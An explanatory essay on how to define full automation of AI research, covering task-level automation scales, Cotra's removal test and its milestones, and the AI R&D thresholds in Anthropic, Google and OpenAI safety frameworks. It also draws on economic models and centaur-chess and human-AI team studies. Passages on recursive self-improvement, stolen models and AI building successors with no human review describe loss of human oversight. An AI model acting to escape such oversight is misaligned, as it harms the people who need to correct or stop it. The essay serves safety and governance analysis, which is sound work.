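# What would count as full automation of AI research and development

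## What AI research consists of and why the definition matters

AI research and development is the work of producing better AI systems, from deciding what to try, through training and testing, to reporting the results. For most of the field's history, people drove every step. Today the leading AI companies' own systems write most of their code, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and those companies are trying to hand much of the remaining work to AI as well. The end point of this process is called full automation, but people who forecast, regulate or announce it mean quite different things by the term.

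*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation" loosely, to cover any use of AI that speeds up the research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets a strict standard under which automation is complete only when AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) develop their own successors and no human directs, executes, reviews or authorizes any of the work.

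How close a company seems to full automation can depend heavily on the measure. A company can truthfully report that AI does nearly all of its research labour, counted in hours worked or lines written, and also that it could not run for a month without its staff. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, holds roughly the second view of today's companies. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that something prevents all humans from doing AI research or engineering, and giant teams of agents take over. She thinks the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she says this is "not entirely obvious".

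The question matters because of a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better systems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which a system can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Chan and colleagues argue that the loop could end in an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Much of their case starts from full automation. They estimate that once AI does all the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They also list things that could slow the loop, including tasks that are hard to automate, so it matters a good deal whether "all the research" includes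 those tasks.

### One improvement from idea to model

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), written by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho for the research institute Epoch AI, divides the work into over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. They modelled it on O*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything they do. OpenAI now sorts its own agents' work by the same six phases in *Research acceleration* (2026).

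Suppose a team wants its next language model to use less computation on long texts. Such models contain a component called attention, which compares the words of a text with one another, and the computation this takes grows steeply as the text gets longer. "Sparse" attention skips most of the comparisons.

Someone must first *decide* that this idea deserves time and computing power ("compute") more than other ideas do. The team then has to *design* the test by choosing which comparisons to skip, how large a model to use, and what result would count as a success. They *build* it by writing the code and preparing the data. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen presented eight AI researchers with nearly this task, which was to replace the attention in an existing model with a sparse version, train the model a little further and evaluate it. One of the eight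 had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Much of the building consists of fixing faults. Owen's other example was a timing error in code for graphics chips, a kind of fault that can be hard to reproduce.

Next the team has to *run* the experiment. Someone watches the training and fixes problems as they emerge, while others keep thousands of chips working. Then the team has to *analyze* the results. Say the new model scores slightly worse than the old one. Either sparse attention is a bad idea here or the code has a mistake, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. One of Owen's interviewees raised this worry about agents, asking whether a researcher should conclude from an agent's reported failure that the method doesn't work or that the agent botched it.

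Finally, the team has to *communicate* its main findings, perhaps in a memo. The work then returns to the first phase, because somebody must decide whether to commit a large amount of compute to a full-scale trial and whether to put the change into the company's main model.

OpenAI describes capabilities as advancing when all of these steps go right together, and a failure at any one of them can delay the whole loop. But the steps take very unequal amounts of time. Owen's researchers described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as slow and equally important. If an AI system took over all the coding and debugging, it would take over most of the hours, but people would still choose the problem. Hours, and any figure for "the share of the work" based on them, are therefore a poor guide to what a person contributes.

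Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task in two wherever they thought AI might automate the halves at very different times. They divided tasks involving research taste especially finely, because people disagree most about those. They call the resulting list a first attempt, and Epoch AI published it in a newsletter whose posts represent only their authors' views. Future AI systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human workflow. They may not need the memo, for example, if they have other ways of passing on what they found. People also dispute which kinds of work the list should include.

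### The automation scale

The same three authors rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it they think current AI automates. They admit the ratings are "quite subjective".

| Rating | Label | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, in the same way as before |
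| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task in a meaningful way | Mostly drive the task, and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

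Up to 4, a higher rating means that AI does more of the task, but the step from 4 to 5 mainly removes the person who supervises and approves. If the agent watching the sparse-attention run overnight restarts it after a crash, the task is rated 4 when an engineer signs off on the fix in the morning and 5 when nobody checks, even though the agent may have done the same things in both cases. A company can therefore reach 5 because its AI has become more reliable or because its staff have stopped checking. It can also stay at 4 indefinitely, however good the AI gets, by continuing to require sign-off. Pistillo and colleagues address this by requiring that agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work.

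*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and web search, uses the same numbers as Epoch AI's scale but defines level 5 differently. At level 4, a system works independently within objectives that humans have set, and at level 5 it also finds research objectives for itself. Epoch AI's scale rates choosing what to work on as a separate task, so an agent could earn a 5 for monitoring training runs without ever choosing a goal. Two developers could therefore both announce "level 5" for the same overnight monitoring job and be making different claims.

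Epoch AI's ratings are also hard to apply to full automation, because they cover tasks one at a time and full automation is a claim about all of them together. An average can understate or overstate automation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company-wide figure can hide a single line of research in which AI already leads every task. An average close to 5 could also hide one task near 0 on which everything else depends.

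Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that AI now does large parts of most research work at Anthropic, but that the company doesn't count any measured part of that work as fully autonomous. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Contributions that do not add up to 100%

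AI can do most of the work while people remain indispensable. Economists have long had terms for this situation, and the example of a bakery can explain it.

A claim that human researchers "add nothing" could mean that one more researcher would make no difference, or that the whole staff could leave without reducing output. A bakery shows how the first can be true when the second is false. Its one oven bakes 100 loaves an hour and each baker can shape 25, so four bakers keep the oven full. Hiring a fifth would not increase output, because the oven has no room for more loaves. Economists call the extra output from adding a little more of one input, with everything else fixed, that input's marginal product. The fifth baker's marginal product is zero, but if all the bakers left, output would fall from 100 loaves an hour to zero.

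Bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A second oven, for example, would give the fifth baker work to do. Substitutes can stand in for each other. Suppose a machine shapes 60 of the 100 loaves and people shape the other 40, with neither able to do more. Losing the machine cuts output by 60% and losing the people cuts it by 40%, so the losses add up to 100%. People assume this kind of split when they hear that AI does 90% of something and conclude that humans must do the remaining 10%. With complements, losing either the bakers or the oven cuts output by 100%, so the losses add up to 200%. With spare capacity, they can add up to less than 100%. If two machines each shape half the loaves but either could fill the oven alone, losing one doesn't reduce output.

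Cotra illustrates this with farming. If no human could do any farm work, ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle and the loss would be 100%, as it would have been in the year 1000. If farmers instead had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, she thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 190% because modern farming depends almost wholly on machines that can do nothing by themselves.

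In AI research, agents seem to be both substitutes for people and complements to them. Within a single task, an agent often substitutes for a person, as when it writes code an engineer would otherwise have written. Across tasks, agents and people look more like complements, since cheap and fast coding makes a good choice of experiment more valuable. Compute also limits progress. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company employing all the most brilliant people in the world, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than companies make today.

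The output of AI research is the rate of progress, or how fast AI systems get better. If every researcher quit tomorrow, existing models would still answer questions, but they might stop improving. Code and experiments are intermediate steps toward progress, and OpenAI concedes that it is uncertain how the amount of code its teams produce relates to the progress of its research. A company could write twice as much code without speeding up its research if code was not the bottleneck.

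### What a change of wording does

Cotra holds that changing the definition can "easily double or triple" the median forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. This is mostly arithmetic. If two milestones lie three years apart, choosing the later one turns a two-year forecast into a five-year forecast but hardly changes a forty-year one.

Her own guesses show the effect. She expects AI to be able to make at least some research progress with no humans within about two years. She expects that losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing the people in about four years, and that people would only slow the work down within about five. A headline could describe any of these three milestones as "full automation". Her preferred definition would be met a little after the second. Under it, the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress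 on relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) would slow by less than 25%. She calls that number "pretty arbitrary", and a larger or smaller one would move the date.

The definition also matters for companies' own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarizes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when the automation of research, rather than extra compute, is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from the policy and an investigation of Anthropic by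 her colleagues at METR that the company had probably crossed it already. Neither condition depends on how many human researchers remain, so a company could meet the threshold while a person still approved every output, or miss it after dismissing its entire research staff if AI then continued the research at the old pace.

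## The view that humans could be removed

On one view, AI research is fully automated once AI could carry it on without people, even if nobody has left. The removal test would check this by comparing how fast AI systems improve with people at work to how fast they would improve if all the people left and the machines stayed.

The argument for this definition is that whether a company employs human researchers depends on more than its technology. Managers may keep researchers out of caution, because a law requires it, or because they expect to need them later. If full automation meant having no human researchers, one of two companies running identical systems could qualify while the other did not, just as the same overnight agent could earn a 4 or a 5 on Epoch AI's scale. The removal test classifies both companies the same way.

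Many of the dangers also arise when the people who usually do the research are absent. Someone who steals a model doesn't get the company's research staff, so what the thief can do next depends on what the model can do without them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which contains the company's rules for severe risks, recommends the strictest security for models that can automate the work of its AI researchers. Google's reason is that such a model could let anyone with enough compute, or AI systems themselves, reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time.

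A company's leaders could also remove their own staff from the work. As long as progress depends on hundreds of researchers, those researchers can slow a project they object to by refusing to work on it. They lose that power if a few executives can carry on without them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers with AI this capable have controls that even a chief executive would find hard to get around.

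The removal test also avoids the problem with averaging task ratings. If the people leave and no machine can do an essential task, progress stops even if the average rating was high.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy. She argues that debates about whether "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) already exists are unproductive, and that a better question is when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. This test is much harder to pass because the systems would also have to maintain and replace the hardware they run on.

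### The retained rate and Cotra's three milestones

The result of a removal test is a ratio, the retained rate:

r = (progress without people) / (progress with people)

If a company's models improve by 10 points a month on some benchmark, and would improve by 4 without the people, r is 0.4. A value of 0 means progress stops, and a value of 1 means it continues at the same pace.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones that any sector of the economy might pass. One is *adequacy*, the first point at which machines make some progress with no humans at all (r is above 0), though they may only be "painstakingly limping along". Another is *supremacy*, the first point at which removing the humans would speed progress up (r is above 1). In chess, her example, a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, who can at best avoid doing harm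 by deferring to it on every move. In AI research, supremacy would mean that explaining things to people and waiting for their decisions slows progress more than their advice speeds it up.

*Parity* lies between the two, and r alone isn't enough to locate it. Cotra defines it as the first point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans. Let h be the share of progress that would remain if the AI were removed and the humans stayed. Removing the humans loses 1 − r and removing the AI loses 1 − h, so removing the AI slows progress more when r is greater than h. Because both shares have the same denominator, this is equivalent to AI alone making faster progress than humans alone.

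Suppose a company makes 10 points of progress a month with everyone at work, and its AI alone would make 3. The company is short of parity if its people alone would make 5 and past parity if they would make only 2, but r is 0.3 in both cases.

The pace of research before AI is only a rough guide to h. AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Engineers who suddenly lost AI would have to maintain a codebase they mostly had not written, so they might do worse than their predecessors did in 2021.

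AI can reach parity without being better than people at everything. Cotra expects that when AI research first reaches parity, humans will still be better at many important subtasks, and losing the humans would still hurt the research a good deal.

### Why less than 25%

In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses a working definition of full automation in which the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. This requires r to be above 0.75, which she considers somewhat better than parity.

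She calls the figure arbitrary because a smaller or larger one would only make the milestone more or less extreme. Adequacy marks a change in kind, from no progress to some, and so does supremacy, from people helping to people getting in the way. Nothing comparable happens at 0.75, so a company at 0.74 would be hard to tell from one at 0.76.

Cotra's claim that the bar is above parity holds only if AI has already sped research up by more than a third. If AI makes progress S times as fast as it would be with people alone, then h is 1/S, and an r of 0.75 is greater than h only when S is more than 4/3. That seems a safe assumption for the leading companies by the time anyone could pass such a test. But a company whose people and machines could each do nearly all the work alone might pass her test and still be below parity.

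The retained rate also doesn't measure how fast the remaining research would be. Suppose a company with AI progresses four times as fast as its people could alone, and r is 0.5. The company fails Cotra's test by a wide margin, but its AI without people would still progress twice as fast as its people without AI. Both the retained rate and this speed matter to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

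People could still be useful at a company that passes the test. Cotra imagines that work there would feel like setting broad goals, such as developing "more sample-efficient optimization algorithms" (training methods that learn more from less data), and handing them to thousands of agents. The agents would run dozens of experiments across hundreds of graphics chips by themselves. Losing the people who set those goals could reduce the company's progress by almost a quarter. Some people think full automation should mean that human work adds nothing, so they use marginal product as their criterion instead.

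### Definitions based on replacement

Other definitions depend on whether AI could take over people's jobs. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA, as systems that can fully automate all the tasks involved in AI R&D. They suggest thinking of these systems as able to substitute for any remote research and development worker at the leading AI companies. The word "remote" excludes work that someone has to do in person, such as installing chips.

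The word "any" is ambiguous. An agent might be able to replace any one researcher while the others stay, partly because the others catch its mistakes. If agents replace all of them at once, and every agent is prone to the same mistake, nobody is left to catch it. Eth and Davidson seem to mean replacing all of them, since they go on to describe AI systems taking over from human researchers altogether. They also argue that soon after ASARA exists, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. That would speed research up a great deal, but r would probably be close to 1, because the automated researchers would be at work whether or not the people stayed.

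Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement requires AI to build its own successor but sets no minimum pace. A system that took ten years to build a slightly better one would qualify. In that respect, the definition is closer to adequacy than to Cotra's 25% standard, though it requires AI to complete a successor, not just make some progress towards one. Anthropic doesn't think its models meet this definition yet, mainly because of large gaps in their judgement about which goals to choose.

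The wording matters most in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where reaching a threshold calls for stronger security or even a halt to development. Each company has one threshold for replacing or outdoing researchers and another for faster progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI still applied it in *Path to Astra*, an assessment of a new model's hacking abilities published on September 1.

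| Company | Version | Replacement or ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Use of the model has sped AI progress up substantially from historical rates |
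| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" exists | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Anthropic's replacement threshold is the closest to a removal test, because it covers the "entire set" of researchers at once. Google's "any team" has the same ambiguity as Eth and Davidson's "any" worker. The cost limits also differ, so agents that could do everything Anthropic's researchers do at four times the price would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

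A company could meet any of the speed thresholds with its whole staff still at work. OpenAI nevertheless equates its "Critical" level, which requires meeting either condition in the table, with "fully automated AI R&D". Its example is an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to its model o3, achieved in four weeks, which implies that the same improvement would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. A thousand researchers with excellent tools might manage that, and progress might still stop as soon as they left. OpenAI's lower level, "High", assumes the researchers are still there, because a model reaches it by helping as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assigned to each researcher as an assistant.

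*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed condition would take effect too late, and that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It proposes instead that development halt once an independent body finds that AI can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months.

Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, according to its policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was the ability to speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers'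 productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. That is harder to meet, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

### What a removal test has to fix

The value of r depends on the rules of the test, including which humans are removed, and Cotra's one-sentence definition leaves most of these rules open. In her version only the technical staff are removed, so a chief executive could stay and keep choosing research goals. If executives were removed too, agents would have to choose the goals, and r could be much lower.

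*How long the test runs* can reverse the result. An imaginary company makes 10 points of progress a month with its people. Under system A, the agents make 9 points in the first month without people because they are finishing experiments that people had planned. Then the good ideas run out and faults build up that no agent can diagnose, so progress falls by a point every month and reaches zero in the tenth. Under system B, the agents need time to take over, making 4 points in the first month, 6 in the second, and 9 in every month after that.

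| Length of test | Progress with people | System A without people | r for system A | System B without people | r for system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 months | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 19 | 0.63 |
| 6 months | 60 | 39 | 0.65 | 46 | 0.77 |
| 12 months | 120 | 45 | 0.38 | 100 | 0.83 |

By Cotra's standard, system A passes over a month and fails badly over a year. System B does the opposite. Eth and Davidson also point out that training each new generation of AI could take months. A one-month test might therefore end before the agents had trained even one successor, in which case it couldn't show the gains from a better successor or the harm from a botched one.

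*Whether the company may reorganise first* matters most for system B. With six months' notice, its staff could write down what they know and let agents practise running the company, so the two bad months would fall before the test began. If the staff left without notice, the test would partly measure how well they had documented their work. Notice is appropriate when the question is whether a company could choose to do without its researchers, but not when it is about theft or a sudden loss of control.

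*Whether compute stays constant* matters because the replacements run on chips too. Say the company has 100 units of compute and uses 20 to run agents and 80 for experiments. When the people leave, it needs another 20 units to run agents that do their work, which leaves 60 for experiments. Even if the new agents are as good as the people were, the company now runs a quarter fewer experiments. It could avoid this by spending the saved salaries on more chips, but then r would partly measure the extra compute. Limits on cost like Anthropic's and Google's are one way to handle this. Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant because they want to know whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion.

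The test can reveal less about rare failures if people may return in an emergency. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, the company's AI model, to look into the problem and gave it very little guidance. In about two hours, Claude found and fixed a fault that would normally have taken people two or three days. This is good evidence that Claude can repair such faults, but a person gave it the problem, which nobody could do in a strict removal test. A high r would be misleading if people came back for only one day a year but everything would have stopped that day without them.

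### Objections

One objection is that nobody would run the test when a system could first pass it. Cotra agrees in the case of adequacy. She thinks no company would bother to hand its research over to AI that was barely up to the job, so the milestone will probably pass unnoticed. The arithmetic supports her, since a company whose r is 0.05 would give up 95% of its progress for as long as the test lasted, just to learn that number. The loss is small only when r is close to 1, and by then most people would have guessed the answer.

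The usual reply is that a claim can be true or false even if nobody runs the decisive experiment. A hospital can estimate from fuel and load whether its backup generator would last a week, without cutting off the mains. Researchers could likewise withdraw people from a single project, or from a whole company for a few days, and extrapolate. This reply seems to defend the definition well, but it is less useful to anyone who needs a rule that takes effect at a definite moment. Anthropic had trouble even with its old entry-level threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. An advantage of speed thresholds is that a company can watch for them while its people keep working. Google, for instance, may use evidence of how much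 AI has sped up its own research to judge whether a model has reached either of its thresholds.

Another fair objection is that bare adequacy might be useless. Cotra imagines tens of thousands of today's agents producing "horrendous slop code" and perhaps, over years, advancing the field slightly. With an r of 0.01, a year of ordinary progress would take a century. Defenders of removability can set a higher bar, as Cotra does. They can also argue that r may not stay low, because agents that make any progress can use it to build better agents. Whether that happens depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Eth and Davidson conclude from past data that AI software has probably been improving fast enough to outweigh this effect. However, their argument starts with systems that can already do all the research, so it gives little reason to expect accelerating progress from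 barely adequate ones.

Finally, being able to remove people is different from removing them. Suppose one company has an r of 0.95 but keeps a thousand researchers, who direct the agents and approve every result, while another has an r of 0.2 and has dismissed everyone, leaving its agents to build successors slowly on their own. Only the first company has fully automated its research by Cotra's definition, and only the second has by the strict standard of Pistillo and colleagues, which leaves humans no part in the work. Someone worried about a stolen model would learn more from Cotra's definition, and someone who wants to know whether a person could still step in and stop a bad decision would learn more from the strict one.

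## The view that humans add nothing

Under Cotra's 25% definition, a company can count as fully automated even if losing its people would reduce its progress by almost a quarter. A stricter view is that research is fully automated only once people no longer improve the result.

The case for the stricter view is that if people still speed up a company's progress, they are still doing some of the work, so it seems wrong to call the automation full. Competition also gives the company a reason to keep them. With an r of 0.8, its AI could carry on alone, but the company would give up a fifth of its progress and a rival that kept its staff would pull ahead. Such a company would still have well-paid researchers who debated which experiment to run and sometimes caught a mistake the agents had missed. Unlike the 25% figure, the stricter criterion also has a natural stopping point, which is when a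 company would do at least as well without the people.

"Humans add nothing" can mean several things. One more researcher may add nothing, like the fifth baker, whose marginal product is zero. A company that stops hiring may therefore still need everyone it has. The current staff as a whole add nothing only when r is 1, and they make things worse when r is above 1, which Cotra calls supremacy.

### A worked example

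A simple formula shows how far these claims can come apart. Let H be the amount of human research labour, A the amount of machine labour, and Y the rate of progress:

Y = (0.5√H + 0.5√A)²

If H = 1 for the present staff and A = 9, then Y = (0.5 + 1.5)² = 4. Without the people, Y falls to 1.5² = 2.25, so r is about 0.56. The marginal product of human labour is the slope of Y as H increases. This slope is 0.5 × (0.5√H + 0.5√A) / √H, which equals 1 here, so 1% more human labour would raise output by about 0.01.

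Now let machine labour grow to 100.

| | A = 9 | A = 100 | A = 100, with coordination costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with people | 4 | 30.25 | 27.25 |
| Output without people | 2.25 | 25 | 25 |
| Retained rate (r) | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Marginal product of human labour | 1 | 2.75 | −0.25 |

Removing people would now reduce output by 17% instead of 44%. But a little more human labour adds almost three times as much output as before, because it complements far more machine labour. This company has fully automated its research by Cotra's standard, but judged by marginal product it is further from full automation than it was when A was 9.

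The last column assumes that each unit of human labour uses up 3 units of output, because agents have to explain their results and wait for decisions. A little more human labour now adds 2.75 units of output per unit of labour and uses up 3, a net loss of 0.25. Yet if a manager dismissed all the existing researchers because new ones slowed the company down, output would fall from 27.25 to 25, a loss of 8%. The company does best by reducing its staff by about 17%, and even then it gains almost nothing.

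If the loss rose to 6, the present staff would lower output from 25 to 24.25, but a staff a fifth of the size would raise it to about 26. In this formula, the first bit of human labour adds so much that a small enough staff is always better than none, however large the loss per person.

People can become a net burden if they delay all the machines. If involving any people at all cuts output by a fixed percentage, then at A = 100 a loss of more than about 17% outweighs everything the present staff contribute. At A = 10,000 the staff raise output by only 2%, so a loss of just over 2% is enough. This could happen even if their ideas were as good as ever, because so much machine labour would be waiting for them.

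These results depend on the formula's assumptions. It assumes that machines can make progress alone, so it leaves out any essential task that only a person can do. In this family of formulas, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 2 here, but if it were 1 or below, output without people would be zero however large A became. The formula also treats all machine labour as alike and leaves out compute for experiments. If a fixed supply of chips limited progress, as the oven limits the bakery, the marginal product of human labour could reach zero even if coordinating with people did not reduce output.

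Economists' models of the whole economy give different results depending on such choices. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) uses the same family of formulas and concludes that the marginal product of human labour may approach zero as AI capital accumulates. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models work as tasks that need different amounts of compute, and finds that wages first rise with automation, then fall steeply as it nears completion. Wages match marginal product in a competitive market, so the rise from 1 to 2.75 may also be followed by a steep fall.

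### Human–computer chess

Chess is the usual test case, because people and computers have played it in every combination and each game has a clear result. Freestyle chess lets entrants use any help they like, and players call a human who works with one or more programs a "centaur". *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) recounts that centaurs consistently won the eight large freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although chess programs were already stronger than any human.

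The humans could contribute without being better than the programs at choosing moves. In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen explains that they could steer a program's search, tell it when to speed up, and set traps for the opponent's program. They could also notice where several programs disagreed and have them examine those points more closely.

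However, centaurs' moves were not clearly better by every measure. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared play from those tournaments with a similar number of performances by computers alone, using a later program as the judge. Centaurs and other freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the judge's choice of move, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Regan attributes the difference in mistakes to one set of computer matches, in which the programs also had more time to calculate.

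Whether the human adds anything to a human-computer chess team could also depend on the time allowed. Cowen reported in 2013 that some players thought humans no longer added anything in ninety-minute games, though they still did at a pace of one day per move.

Those players may have concluded too early that humans add nothing. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) described a tournament at roughly that pace with 30 entrants. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led computers playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5 over 96 games. A human-led team called Intagrand won the tournament, as The Week in Chess reported in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*. This is weak evidence, though. Centaurs had the white pieces, which move first, more often than the computers did, and they scored less than half the points when they had Black. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap this large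 would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. Entrants also chose whether to play as centaurs and used different hardware.

By 2017 the gap had almost disappeared. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by Ozymandias and Steamhammer, gives performance ratings that Ozymandias, one of the entrants, worked out for everyone after about twenty rounds. Among players with more than one game, a computer entry called Zor came first, and three centaurs were within 13 rating points of it. A 13-point advantage would give the stronger side about 52 points in 100 games. The data were messy because the official record had the wrong playing mode for at least eight games.

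*$20,000 ICUC* is another thread with posts by Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias. In it, Ozymandias still thought a centaur played better than a computer, but by a negligible amount. Thomas Zipproth, who built opening books for chess programs, warned that mouse slips and lost connections would come to dominate the results. Centaurs had to enter their moves by hand, so some of these errors happened only because a person was playing.

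In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, humans stayed useful for longer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards describes how he once won games by finding moves whose strength only became clear further ahead than the programs of the time could search. By the time he won the 32nd world championship, he needed only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now often end without a win. In November 2025, readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* debated a new scoring rule that would separate players whose games all end in draws.

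The centaurs' advantage seems to have been real until 2008, doubtful in 2014 and negligible by 2017, except perhaps at very slow speeds. The criterion calls for testing the same program on the same hardware with and without a person, and none of these tournaments did that.

Shoresh and Loewenstein came closer with simulated chess teams. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between them. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a fixed opponent, Leela alone scored 0.35, and the team scored 0.54. With much stronger versions of Leela, the team lost its advantage. But an idealised manager, which could simulate the rest of the game after each move, still did better with both programs than Leela did alone. Maia still found the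 better move in a few important positions, but no practical manager could tell which ones. Human researchers could similarly end up having good ideas that nobody can reliably tell from the bad ones.

How much this implies for research is open to dispute. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes an estimate by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. One commenter objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that Cowen and the former world champion Garry Kasparov had generalised from the same games when they liked the conclusion. This reply doesn't answer the objection, though it is a fair complaint about Cowen and Kasparov. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a human partner eventually has nothing left to improve. AI research has no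 obvious equivalent limit.

### Experiments with human–AI teams

Experiments on other tasks have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary. On average, by the measures the experimenters used, the combinations did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

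People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, and together they reached 69%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

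The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Most of those experiments used older AI that could not generate text or images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. But when the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they found a larger loss. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. In the 171 results that included AI working alone, combinations of people and AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the two. Combinations did relatively well when people and AI divided the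 work. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

People and AI may do better together when they can converse. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. Even a weak model that scored 39% alone raised people's results by 16 percentage points, and people improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of experiments, where the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation but people could not discuss them with it, the combination did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

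Nearly all of this evidence concerns one person and one AI on a short task with a known answer. Researchers at an AI company work for months on problems whose answers nobody knows, and they can hand over the parts that AI does better. They are more like the teams that divided the work than like someone who overrules an AI about a hotel review. The hotel review task is a closer match for a company whose staff must approve every result, because staff could make the research worse by overruling an AI whose judgement was better than theirs.

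### Comparative advantage

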